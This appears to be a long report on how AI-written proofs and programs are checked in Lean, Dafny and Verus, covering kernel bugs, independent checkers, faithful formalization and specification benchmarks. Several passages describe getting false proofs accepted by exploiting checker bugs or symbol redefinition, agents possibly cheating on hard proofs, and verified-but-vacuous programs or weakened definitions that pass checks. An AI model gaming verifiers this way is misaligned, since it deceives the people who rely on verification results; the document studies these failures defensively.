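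The proof interprets Lean's types as sets and its terms as members of those sets. A statement is a type, so it becomes a set whose members are its proofs, and a false statement becomes the empty set. The theorem is that everything Con-leche accepts fits this interpretation. If Con-leche accepted a proof of a false statement, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

Con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory used for the interpretation is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so Lean can't prove that Lean is safe without an assumption like this. The interpretation follows earlier work by Mario Carneiro, who also wrote lean4lean. According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), that work showed that Lean's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory remains consistent when one adds any finite number of inaccessible cardinals.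 These are infinite sizes so large that the ordinary axioms can't prove they exist. Few mathematicians expect a contradiction there, but nobody can rule one out.

The official kernel checked con-leche's soundness proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. Claude wrote con-leche and its soundness proof under Breitner's close supervision, so the same family of AI models produced both the Riemann proof and one of the programs that checked it. This would be worrying if con-leche were the only checker, but other authors wrote nanoda and the official kernel.

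Even with a correct checking algorithm, con-leche can still go wrong when it runs, because it depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into a Rust program, con-ron, and used Aeneas, the tool from Microsoft's SymCrypt project, to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. De Moura recommends checking a proof with both programs because he thinks it very unlikely that Lean's compiler and Rust's have the same bug.

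### Bugs in the kernel

According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history. He also points to a public list of critical bugs in Rocq (formerly Coq) that its developers maintain. The attempt to verify a checker for Lean 4 exposed one soundness bug, which *Lean4Lean* reports as fixed.

In the most serious case, in July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof even though it contained no `sorry`, the placeholder that lets Lean accept a step without proof. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, from which any statement can be proved. De Moura (2026)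 reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that his team had a fix ready one hour after Gopinathan's report.

The kernel converts some complicated data types into simpler ones before it checks them. In rare cases the conversion dropped part of the definition, so the kernel never checked that part, and it could contain nonsense. Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the nonsense, but in the disproof the definition went straight to the kernel. Some people suggested blocking that route. De Moura replied that a determined attacker has other ways around the interface, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own.

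Independent checkers are meant to catch this kind of bug, but the disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug let the disproof through. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and the current version included the fix. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied that part of the kernel's design.

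Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Either way, the case weakens the argument that two kernels are unlikely to share a bug. That argument works for false proofs that arise by accident, but someone trying to get a false proof accepted can look for a different bug in each kernel and write a proof that uses both, and AI makes that search easier.

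AI also helps defenders find mistakes in the kernel. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a model specialized in cybersecurity to look for more, and it found several, all of which nanoda would have caught. Breitner describes a short spike of such discoveries in 2026 in the Lean kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants.

Neither de Moura nor Breitner mentions a published theorem that turned out to be false because of a kernel bug. This is not very surprising, because the July bug involved a strange definition that an ordinary proof has no reason to contain, so fixing the kernel does not affect ordinary proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and three have since been retracted because of a sign error. According to Xena, none of the three came with Lean code.

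### Accepted without a real proof

It is easier to fool the software and people around the kernel than the kernel itself. In May 2025 the researcher Jason Rute complained on Lean's discussion forum that this took very little effort. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) mentions a subtle case involving the AI company DeepSeek and gives a simpler example of Rute's own. An author can change what a familiar symbol means within a file, so that Lean proves a harmless statement but displays it as an absurd one. The kernel makes no mistake here, but the official tools Rute tried gave no warning.

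A more recent case involved a fault in how Lean handled text. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a tiny file with Lean's blue marks beside it, which normally indicate a checked proof. Ilunga's colleagues at the security company Trail of Bits found the fault while testing GPT-5.6 on code review. The fault was outside the kernel, affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and has since been fixed.

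A program trained by reinforcement learning could come across such a fault without intending to deceive, which is why AlphaProof's developers had every finished proof rechecked. General-purpose agents might also cheat deliberately when the real proof is too hard. Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to, and that he knows only of publicity stunts that made it look as if one had. This is reassuring, but he could see only the attempts that somebody noticed and published.

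Lean's developers have responded with a series of checks. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says the blue marks are enough for everyday work among honest people. Another check, lean4checker, sends the stored proofs through the kernel again, which exposes code that added a theorem without having it checked. For proofs that may be malicious, the guide recommends Comparator, which builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it. Outside the sandbox, Comparator runs one or more checkers on the export and confirms that the theorem matches the statement in a separate, trusted file.

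This would deal with Rute's example, because redefining a symbol in the submitted file doesn't change the trusted one. The checks on the Riemann proof worked in much the same way, with Mathlib's definition as the trusted statement.

The guide also lists what Comparator's users still have to assume: Lean's logic is sound, the sandbox is secure, Comparator itself works correctly, no bug affects all the checkers at once, and the person who wrote the trusted file got the statement right.

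The Lean Kernel Arena addresses the danger of shared bugs. It is a public collection of checkers, 36 by December 2026, with a common set of tests. These now include the July exploit, so anyone can test whether a new checker would have caught the false disproof. Lean 4.35.0 also added a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that runs the official kernel and all four others in the table on a user's project. The developers ask users to report any disagreements.

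These checks take little computing time today, but that may change as AI-written proofs get longer. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He writes that the current way of exporting proofs to external checkers doesn't scale that far, so the Lean FRO is working on a more compact format and on checkers that recheck only what has changed.

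### Correct, but not yet understood

Mathematicians had specific reasons to believe Alpöge's proof before anyone had understood it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formalized proof "exceedingly likely to be correct", according to ENTER.CO, and added that no human understands it yet. This response suggests a third possibility besides the two that De Millo and colleagues thought people had with an unreadable proof, which were to believe it blindly or not at all.

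A correct proof is useful even if no one understands it. Number theorists have proved many results by assuming that the Riemann Hypothesis or its generalized version is true. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that a correct proof confirms those results at once. Nobody needs to know how the proof works to rely on them, just as the user of a verified encryption library doesn't need to read its proof.

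But mathematicians had wanted the proof mainly for the ideas they expected it to contain. In a March 2026 interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Terence Tao said that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Fields medallist James Maynard was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Rubinstein has released a draft explaining the methods, and Alpöge says he wants to understand the whole argument and rewrite it for human readers.

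A rival proof shows how slow traditional review can be. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a 900-page draft, written without AI, with other mathematicians. Understanding AI reports that they are still working through it. If Masullo's proof is right, readers will probably learn more per page from it than from the one Alpöge announced, but for now they know much less about whether it is right.

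The Clay Mathematics Institute requires a solution to be understood as well as correct. Under its rules, a solution must appear in a suitable publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it before the institute considers a prize. On 22 November its website still listed the problem as unsolved. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance". But the institute expects that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous, and it defends its unhurried process. It has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

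### What would overturn the result

A bug in one checker would not by itself undermine the Riemann proof, because the others accepted it too. A proof of `False` that all the current checkers accepted, including con-leche and con-ron, would be much more serious. Even then, Alpöge's proof might not depend on the fault. Someone could find out by fixing the checkers and running them again on the same export, which would probably take minutes or hours. Referees who lost confidence in their earlier reading of an ordinary paper would have to start over.

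If the set theory behind con-leche's guarantee turned out to be contradictory, the guarantee would no longer hold, but the contradiction would not identify a faulty step in the proof. It would also be a problem for mathematicians who have never used Lean.

The most direct refutation would be a nontrivial zero of the zeta function off the critical line. Mathematicians can locate zeros by computer with strict limits on the error, so such a zero would be very hard to dismiss. It would mean that all the checkers, their shared logic or Mathlib's definition was wrong. Someone could also find a fault in the definition by reading it closely. In that case, every checker would have worked correctly, but Alpöge would have proved a different theorem.

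## Whether AI can translate mathematics into formal statements faithfully

The Riemann Hypothesis is an easy case because Mathlib already contains a formal statement of it. Most mathematical claims have no existing formal statement, and AI increasingly writes one.

Mathematics should be the easiest subject to translate into formal statements. Mathematicians agree on what a prime number or a continuous function is, Mathlib already defines many of these terms, and there is usually a textbook to check the result against. A company's refund rules have none of these advantages. If AI often mistranslates mathematics, it will probably have at least as much trouble with other subjects. The comparison is rough, though, because a theorem about perfectoid spaces is much harder to state than the requirement that a list be sorted.

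### How often the translations are right

How faithful AI translations seem depends on who judges them. Lean experts accepted 60% of the Olympiad statements they checked from AlphaProof's translator in 2024, and today's models are surely better. But a newer and much larger project shows that a developer's figure for faithfulness can be far from a reader's.

In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code and 45,000 verified declarations. For one of the books, Meta reported that the AI had formalized 56% of the target statements. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who read the results. Jack McCarthy could not find any statement from that book without a fatal error, so he put the figure at 0%. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that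 the AI had proved only what Mathlib already contained.

These are forum posts about only two of the 26 books, and Bastounis and colleagues chose them to support their own case. Still, a gap between 56% and 0% is hard to explain by a small difference in how strict the judges were. Meta checked whether the translations were faithful, but mainly by using other AI models, which may misread the textbook in the same way as the model that wrote the translation.

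### A problem with two opposite answers

The Clay Mathematics Institute has published an official description of each Millennium Prize Problem, so these problems should be hard to misstate. One of them concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Roughly, the problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time.

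Joseph (2025), in *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems*, released a collection with Lean versions of all seven problems. By January 2026 it contained this definition of what it means for a smooth solution to exist:

```
def ExistenceOfSmoothSolution (problem : MillenniumProblem) : Prop :=
  ∃ sol : SmoothSolution problem.nse, sol.T = (⊤ : WithTop ℝ)
```

`T` is the time until which the solution lasts, and `⊤` stands for infinity, so the definition requires a solution that lasts forever. But elsewhere the file declares `T` to be a real number. No real number is infinite, so no flow, not even still water, can meet the requirement.

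Tomas Skrivan noticed this while reading the file on his phone, and described it in *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, a forum thread started by Freeman (2026). A little over an hour later, Mirek Olšák posted a four-step proof that smooth solutions never exist. It assumes that one exists, unfolds the definition to get the claim that a real number equals infinity, and has Lean simplify this claim to false.

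Olšák then also proved the opposite, that no solution ever breaks down. In the file, each solution came with a domain, the region where the equations have to hold. The file gave the domain a default value, apparently because its author thought this would make the value permanent, but anyone could replace it. Olšák replaced it with the empty set, which has no points where the equations could fail, so he could extend any solution for as long as he liked.

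The collection also combined the two possible answers into one statement to prove: either smooth solutions exist, or they break down. If both halves had been stated correctly, this would have amounted to "A or not A", which anyone can prove without knowing anything about fluids. According to the project's history in *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, the developers removed this combined statement in June 2026, but it came back in July and they removed it again in September.

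A wider review that September, with help from Kevin Buzzard, found more faults. The Lean version of P versus NP put every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. That would have made it easy to prove that P and NP differ, because there are problems no computer can solve. The Hodge conjecture concerns certain geometric shapes, but the file defined them so that none had any points, which made the conjecture trivially true. A two-dimensional toy model could satisfy the existence part of the Yang–Mills statement. The developers corrected the P versus NP statement but withdrew the other two as targets, and described writing faithful versions as substantial projects.

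Skrivan remembered the collection as mostly AI-generated, so many of these mistakes may be a model's, though they don't give an error rate for any particular model. But they concerned some of the most famous problems in mathematics, and the Navier–Stokes ones stayed in the collection for months after people first complained about the collection. The contest problems in miniF2F had similar faults. In the same thread, Jason Rute wrote that he wasn't worried about a faulty proof of a Millennium problem, because the Lean community would quickly find the fault. He worried more about little theorems that nobody would check so closely.

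### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, with a Lean proof to confirm it. The main equation is:

```
∂v/∂t + (v·∇)v = ν Δv − ∇p + f
```

Here v is the velocity of the fluid, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is an external force, such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of the fluid, and the right side adds up what causes it. The official description lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Under statements A and B, smooth flows stay smooth when there is no external force. Under C and D, there is some smooth starting flow and some smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts forever. A and C are about unlimited space, while B and D are about space that repeats at regular intervals.

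OpenAI gave the four versions to separate groups of AI agents. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). It had a proof of C and D about 88 hours after the first agents started. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex. The vortex grows longer and thinner and spins faster until its speed becomes infinite, while its total energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra, a different model from the one that found the proof, then took 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof in Lean.

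*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimates that formalizing the 166-page paper by hand would have taken 132,800 hours. Cook starts from a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a 40-hour week, and supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. He compares the total with the 17 hours the AI took and concludes that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude. But his factor of 20 is a guess, and he is comparing hours of human work with elapsed time on a great many computers. A reader of his blog put the computing cost at one or two million dollars, without giving a source. If that is right, the AI was only about ten times cheaper than the mathematicians would have been. Even a tenfold saving is large, but nearly all of it is in the proof. The formal statements of C and D are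 a tiny part of the code, and someone still has to compare them with the official description.

Few mathematicians doubt the result. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the code compiles and that the community seems to agree the proof is correct. De Moura told Superinteressante that members of the Lean community had also run the proof through checkers they built themselves. OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, includes instructions for rechecking the proof with Comparator.

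The public dispute is about the external force in OpenAI's proof. Most specialists want to know whether a fluid can break down on its own, but the proof relies on a carefully designed force to cause the breakdown. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett calls this a loophole in how the question was framed. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told him that OpenAI had settled the problem as Clay posed it, but that "the most important problem is unsolved." Within two weeks of the announcement, three other mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't work without the force. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach that OpenAI's agents followed, replied that every known fluid is under some external force, so including one makes complete sense.

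Charles Fefferman allowed for a force when he wrote the official description in 2000, so OpenAI's formal statement can be faithful to that text even if most specialists had something else in mind. Comparing the Lean file with the official description would not have revealed this difference. OpenAI's search also made a loophole more likely to matter, because it let agents try every permitted version, and such a search tends to succeed first on the easiest one.

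### Whether the written proof is correct too

A Lean proof of a theorem doesn't show that the accompanying paper's proof is correct. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for that argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1 and the original expression gives 1. The model returned a correct Lean proof based on the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original proof was correct.

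Something similar happened in the Navier–Stokes formalization. One lemma in OpenAI's paper is about functions F on a two-dimensional surface that repeats in both directions. An operation N measures how fast such a function changes in one fixed direction, and N⁻¹ reverses N. Later steps need to know that N⁻¹F does not vary too wildly, so the lemma limits the size of its derivatives by the size of the derivatives of F. The two versions differ in how many derivatives of F they need:

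```
written proof:  m + 4 derivatives of F control m derivatives of N⁻¹F
Lean proof:     m + 5 derivatives of F control m derivatives of N⁻¹F
```

The numbers come from writing F as a sum of waves. If F has s derivatives of limited size, a wave of frequency k has a height of at most about 1/kˢ. Taking m derivatives multiplies the height by about kᵐ, and N⁻¹ can multiply it by another k. With s = m + 4, this leaves 1/k³ for each wave. The number of waves with frequency near k grows in proportion to k, so together they contribute about 1/k², which has a finite sum over all frequencies. The Lean proof starts with one more derivative and gets 1/k⁴ per wave, so the sum converges faster.

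The Lean lemma is weaker because it assumes more about F. The theorem is unaffected, since F is smooth and so has all the derivatives the lemma requires, but Lean never checked the written estimate with four derivatives. Bastounis and colleagues found a second mismatch in an estimate of the pressure, where the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. The paper cites a fairly advanced result there, and the Lean proof uses an easier one.

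Bastounis and colleagues complain that people may take the paper's lemmas as verified when Lean has verified other lemmas. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Someone who only wants to know whether statement C is true can ignore this complaint, but anyone who wants to use the four-derivative estimate in another paper has to check it by hand. That step looks manageable, but the paper has 166 pages, and the mathematicians who spoke to NPR found it almost unreadable.

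AI also helped find the mismatches. Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra which passages worried them, and it located each mismatch in just over three minutes. They then had to confirm its answers by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also make a much stronger claim, that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem. That is the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop, and Turing proved that no program can solve it in every case. Their argument uses a strange piece of textbook mathematics. Let p be a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and suppose the textbook contains this:

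```
n = the smallest natural number for which
    p(n, x₁, ..., x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers
r = 1/(n + 1)
claim: (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1
```

The claim holds for any number r, but r may not exist. With the simpler polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, for example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so there is no smallest n without a solution. But Lean's usual function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. This makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, so the claim becomes 4 = 1 + 2 + 1, which Lean accepts. The Lean theorem is therefore about the number 1, even though the number described in the textbook doesn't exist.

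Bastounis and colleagues require a faithful translator to refuse such a text, so it must determine, for every polynomial, whether r exists. They prove that no program can do this, even with access to an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. The device would be enough for any single n, because we could write a program that tries all values of x₁ to x₉ until it finds a solution, and use the device to check whether that program ever stops. But to learn that r doesn't exist, we would have to check every n, and there are infinitely many. By adding further layers of "for every" and "there exists", Bastounis and colleagues get versions of the problem that more powerful imaginary devices can't solve either.

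The theorem rules out only a translator that always gives an answer and is never wrong, for every text anyone could write. It allows one that handles every textbook in print but fails on some artificial polynomials, or one that sometimes answers "I don't know". Proving theorems is also undecidable in general, yet AI proves many of them. The theorem gives no estimate of how often AI mistranslates ordinary mathematics. McCarthy found errors in ordinary textbook statements, so the theorem does not explain Meta's failure, although Bastounis and colleagues suggest it does.

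It is also doubtful that the difficulty lies in translation. A human mathematician could translate the passage without knowing whether r exists, either by writing "if there is such an n" in front of the claim or by leaving the existence of n as a gap marked `sorry`. Bastounis and colleagues might object that the first option changes the claim, since the author assumed that r exists, but the second keeps the claim intact and shows the reader what is missing. Nobody can fill that gap in every case, but that is a problem about polynomials rather than meaning.

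The example does point to a practical danger, because translators can easily overlook that Mathlib's functions often return a default value where a mathematician would call the result undefined.

### Ways to check a translation

Expert review caught most of the mistakes described in this section. Skrivan needed only a few minutes with the Navier–Stokes file because he knew both Lean and the equations. But few people know both, and omissions are harder to notice than errors in what is written. A proper review also requires reading every definition the statement depends on, including the default values.

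To save expert time, a second model can translate the Lean code back into English, so that anyone who knows the subject can compare the result with the original. But names in the code may mislead the second model. It could easily translate a definition called `ExistenceOfSmoothSolution` as a claim that a smooth solution exists for all time, which is what the author intended but not what the code means. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would then have to check the back-translation for faithfulness too. They are right, but an imperfect back-translation can still expose some errors.

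A more rigorous method is to prove that two versions of a statement are equivalent. The Millennium collection includes such a proof for the Riemann Hypothesis, showing that its version is equivalent to Mathlib's. The Navier–Stokes problem is another good candidate, because Google DeepMind has published its own Lean version of the four Clay statements. DeepMind's equations apply from time zero onwards, while the Millennium collection's apply only after time zero. If different people wrote the two versions, a proof that they are equivalent would make a slip in either one unlikely, but it would not reveal a misunderstanding that both groups shared.

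The proof of equivalence also has to rely on what the two statements mean. Otherwise it may be trivial, a problem Theorem Labs had to rule out for its Rocq translations. Any two proved statements are logically equivalent, so now that OpenAI has proved statement C, someone could prove it equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2.

Authors can also check a definition by proving small facts that should follow if it is right. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* includes several about divergence, which measures whether fluid appears or disappears at a point. An incompressible fluid must have zero divergence. Lean also gives divergence a default value of zero wherever the flow has no derivative, so such a flow could count as incompressible. DeepMind's definition of a solution prevents this by requiring smoothness separately, and the file documents the default value for anyone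 who reuses the definition of divergence. The file also contains proofs that a constant flow has zero divergence and that the divergences of two smooth flows add up when the flows are added.

Such a test would have exposed the first error in the Millennium collection. If Joseph had tried to prove that a fluid at rest with no force on it has a solution that lasts forever, he would have failed and looked for the reason. The collection now has a library of these tests, and its developers ask contributors who change a statement to add a test showing that the new version isn't trivially true or false. The tests are easy to rerun after every change. But each one catches only a mistake that somebody anticipated, and no number of them could have revealed that specialists cared more about fluids with no force on them.

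### Who checks 16 million lines

All these methods require some human attention for each statement, and AI now produces far more statements than people can read. For example, Axiom has announced that its AI agents translated about 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry and related subjects, into some 16 million lines of Lean, according to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*.

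Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is almost as long, at 13 million lines, but its readers need to check only one short statement. The Stacks Project is a library whose definitions and theorems mathematicians will want to use, so every one has to be faithful. Ashwin Swaminathan of Axiom said that researchers in algebraic geometry now have a foundation for verifying new work in Lean. A wrong definition in that foundation would affect every new theorem that depends on it.

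UA.News reports that a proof assistant verified the code, but it doesn't report who compared the definitions with the originals. At one page an hour, which is probably optimistic, someone who knows both Lean and algebraic geometry would need 7,654 hours to compare the whole work, or almost four years full-time.

The connections between the pages provide some protection against wrong definitions. If the AI had defined a central concept wrongly, it would probably have failed to prove some well-known theorem about it hundreds of pages later. This check works best when a definition is too loose, because it then includes objects for which the theorem is false. It works badly when a definition is too strict, and if nothing satisfies the definition, as with the Hodge shapes that had no points, every theorem about it becomes easy to prove. To catch these cases, someone has to prove that the standard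 examples satisfy each definition.

Axiom could also ask outside specialists to compare a random sample of definitions with the originals. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. That would be much better evidence than the number of lines, and would take far less work than reading everything. But if the library had 5,000 definitions, an error rate just under 1% would still leave almost 50 wrong definitions that nobody had identified.

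## Whether specifications for software can be written and checked cheaply

Developers rarely start from anything as precise as a mathematics textbook. They may have a few sentences of English, which someone has to turn into a precondition and a postcondition. Sceptics expect most of the cost of verified software to come from this step, while many optimists expect AI to take it over too.

Researchers have tested AI's ability to write specifications mostly on short programming exercises. They give a model an exercise and compare the specification it writes with one that experts wrote or approved.

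### Scores on short exercises

The largest of these tests is *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), which collects 1,006 puzzles from LeetCode and Codeforces, two websites where programmers practise and compete. Each puzzle has an English description, a specification for the Verus verifier, a Rust program that the website accepted as correct, and a proof. In one task, a model must write the specification from the English description alone.

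The researchers score a specification's precondition and postcondition separately. The precondition has to allow exactly the same inputs as the experts' precondition, so GPT-5.5 tries to prove that each implies the other, and Verus checks the proofs. Postconditions are harder to compare this way, so a tool called Post2Exe turns the postcondition into an ordinary program that should accept every correct output and reject every wrong one. If the proof or the conversion fails, experts compare the specifications by hand.

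GPT-5.5 did best, with 57.2% of its specifications correct. It wrote correct Rust code for 97.5% of the same puzzles. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 27.2% on specifications and Gemini 3.1 Pro 22.6%, although both wrote correct code more than 94% of the time.

These scores probably understate what the models can do. About 72% of GPT-5.5's failures were syntax errors, which Verus would have pointed out, but the models had one attempt each and couldn't run it. Syntax errors are also harmless, since nobody can verify anything against a specification that Verus can't read. Specifications that Verus can read but that mean the wrong thing are dangerous, and by the paper's figures they made up about 12% of GPT-5.5's attempts and 37% of Claude Opus 4.7's. The test does not include GPT-6 Astra or other models released since spring 2026.

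*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar task with 189 exercises in Lean. An AI prover first tries to settle whether the model's specification agrees with the reference, and if it can't, the researchers fall back on tests. One exercise is to remove the entry at position k from an array, counting from zero. The right precondition is that k is smaller than the length of the array. If a model writes "smaller than the length minus one", the program no longer has to handle the last entry. If it writes "smaller than the length plus one", the program has to remove an entry that doesn't exist. The best model of 2025, OpenAI's o3, got 52.3% of its specifications right. Showing the models a correct program barely helped them write the specification, and sometimes made the result worse.

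The exercises in both tests are clearer than most real requests. Ye and colleagues found some of the original descriptions too short and ambiguous to turn into specifications, so they rewrote them by hand to state the purpose, inputs and outputs in detail. That rewriting is part of the work of specifying software, but the models' scores don't include it. For industrial requirements, Beg and colleagues cite an older system that converted 71% of a set of automotive requirements from Bosch into formal specifications. They also find that AI tools are more reliable at writing single conditions than full specifications.

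### Eighty faulty reference specifications

The strictest of the three tests is *CLEVER* (2025), with 161 exercises in Lean. A model has to write a specification and prove it equivalent to one written by a person, which means exactly the same programs satisfy both. It also has to write a program and prove it correct. When the test came out, the best models completed all these steps for one exercise.

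A year later, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with AI agents that could run Lean and correct their mistakes. In up to three rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 proved its specification equivalent to the reference for 67 exercises. When it failed, it often claimed, with an argument or a counterexample, that the reference was wrong. Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications to be arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed these findings and accepted all of them.

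Most of the faults were slips in writing Lean. In 15 specifications the author had written "and" where "if ... then" was needed. For example, suppose a function should return 0 when its input list is empty:

```
intended:  if the list is empty, then the result is 0
written:   the list is empty, and the result is 0
```

The second version is false for every non-empty list, so no program can satisfy it. In 21 other cases the author had misinterpreted the exercise. People had written these specifications carefully for a public test, and the programs were only a few lines long.

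Another 13 references were acceptable, but the agent had chosen a different reading that the English also allowed. These differences mostly concerned edge cases, such as an empty list that the description didn't mention. Sosso and colleagues then asked Claude to write out every reasonable reading of the 105 exercises it had not yet matched in the second round. It wrote 290 specifications, of which 15 matched a reference. More skill at Lean won't help much with these ambiguities, because someone has to say which behaviour they want.

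By the agents' own judgment, Claude eventually wrote a valid specification for 98.8% of the exercises. A safer figure is 81%: of the 80 exercises with sound reference specifications, Claude proved its own specification equivalent to the reference for 65. This is a large improvement on the original results, and it supports the optimists' view that AI can write specifications for small, well-described programs. But a company could not assume that a specification written by an expert would be right either.

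### Accepted by the verifier

A developer who hears that a program is "verified" will probably assume that someone has proved that it does its job. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, show how far this can be from the truth. They separate three questions:

1. Did the verifier accept the program?
2. Does the proof refer to the stated specification?
3. Does the specification capture what the user wanted?

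For the second question, they wrote an automatic check that passes a Dafny program if at least one of its postconditions mentions a condition defined in the separate specification file. The check takes less than a hundredth of a second.

They applied it to a system from 2025 that writes programs in Dafny and then translates them into Python. They rebuilt the system with Claude Opus 4.7 and gave it ten attempts at each exercise in three public collections. The largest gap appeared on HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short exercises:

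| Collection | Attempts accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs that refer to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | about 11% | 2.3% |

If a program has no postcondition, Dafny still checks that the program terminates and never reads outside an array, but it doesn't check that the answer is right. Of the 1,640 HumanEval programs, 92.6% passed the usual tests, but 370 failed a stricter set of tests for the same exercises. Dafny had rejected only 15 programs, so at least 355 of those 370 had passed its checks.

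The 1.9% is easy to misread because the system's instructions never asked for postconditions. They included an example program without one, along with some expected outputs. Dafny assumes these outputs are correct during verification, and the program checks them only when it runs. Claude copied this pattern. Vempaty and colleagues therefore don't blame the 2025 system, and object only to using the acceptance rate as a measure of its quality. The experiment doesn't show how often Claude would leave out the postcondition if the instructions asked for one.

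A missing reference also doesn't prove that a specification is empty. The postcondition `r == 2 * x` fully specifies a function that doubles a number, but the check would reject it because it doesn't mention another file. The share of accepted HumanEval programs with no postcondition at all, 94.7%, is more telling.

### The largest number in a list

Vempaty and colleagues illustrate the three questions with a function that returns the largest number in a list. Here is a version of their example in Dafny:

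```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int) {
  m in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= m
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

The first part defines a correct answer m as a number in the list such that no number in the list is larger. The method always returns 0, which is wrong for the list 5, 3, 7. Dafny still accepts the program because the method has no postcondition, so nothing connects it to the definition. The automatic check would reject the program because the postcondition is missing.

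Now suppose that the author adds the missing line:

```
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)
```

Dafny can no longer verify the method, since 0 isn't always in the list. The author could write a proper search through the list and prove that it works. But it is easier to change the definition:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int) {
  m >= 0
}
```

Dafny now accepts the method that returns 0. The program also passes the automatic check, because its postcondition mentions `MaxCorrect`. To find the fault, someone has to compare the definition with the meaning of "largest" or try it on an example. The definition accepts 0 as an answer for the list 5, 3, 7, and it rejects the right answer, −2, for the list −5, −2.

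To measure how often programs fail in this way, Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, which releases only components that pass the automatic check. It writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Rust. On one collection of exercises, it produced 1,080 fully verified programs, of which 124 (11.5%) failed tests that had been withheld from the system. On the LeetCode puzzles from an earlier version of VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Weak specifications, the translation into Rust or the tests themselves could have caused these failures, and the figures don't separate these causes.

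A program can also be right while its specification is wrong. On the LeetCode puzzles, 1,316 of the verified programs passed their tests, but only 535 of those (41%) also passed the full VeriContest evaluation, which compares the specification with the experts' version. Since the programs worked, most of the failures probably came from the specifications, though some of the rejected specifications may have been reasonable alternatives like those in CLEVER. Someone who tested these programs would have found nothing wrong, but anyone who later changed the code and relied on the specification to catch mistakes would have had less protection than they thought.

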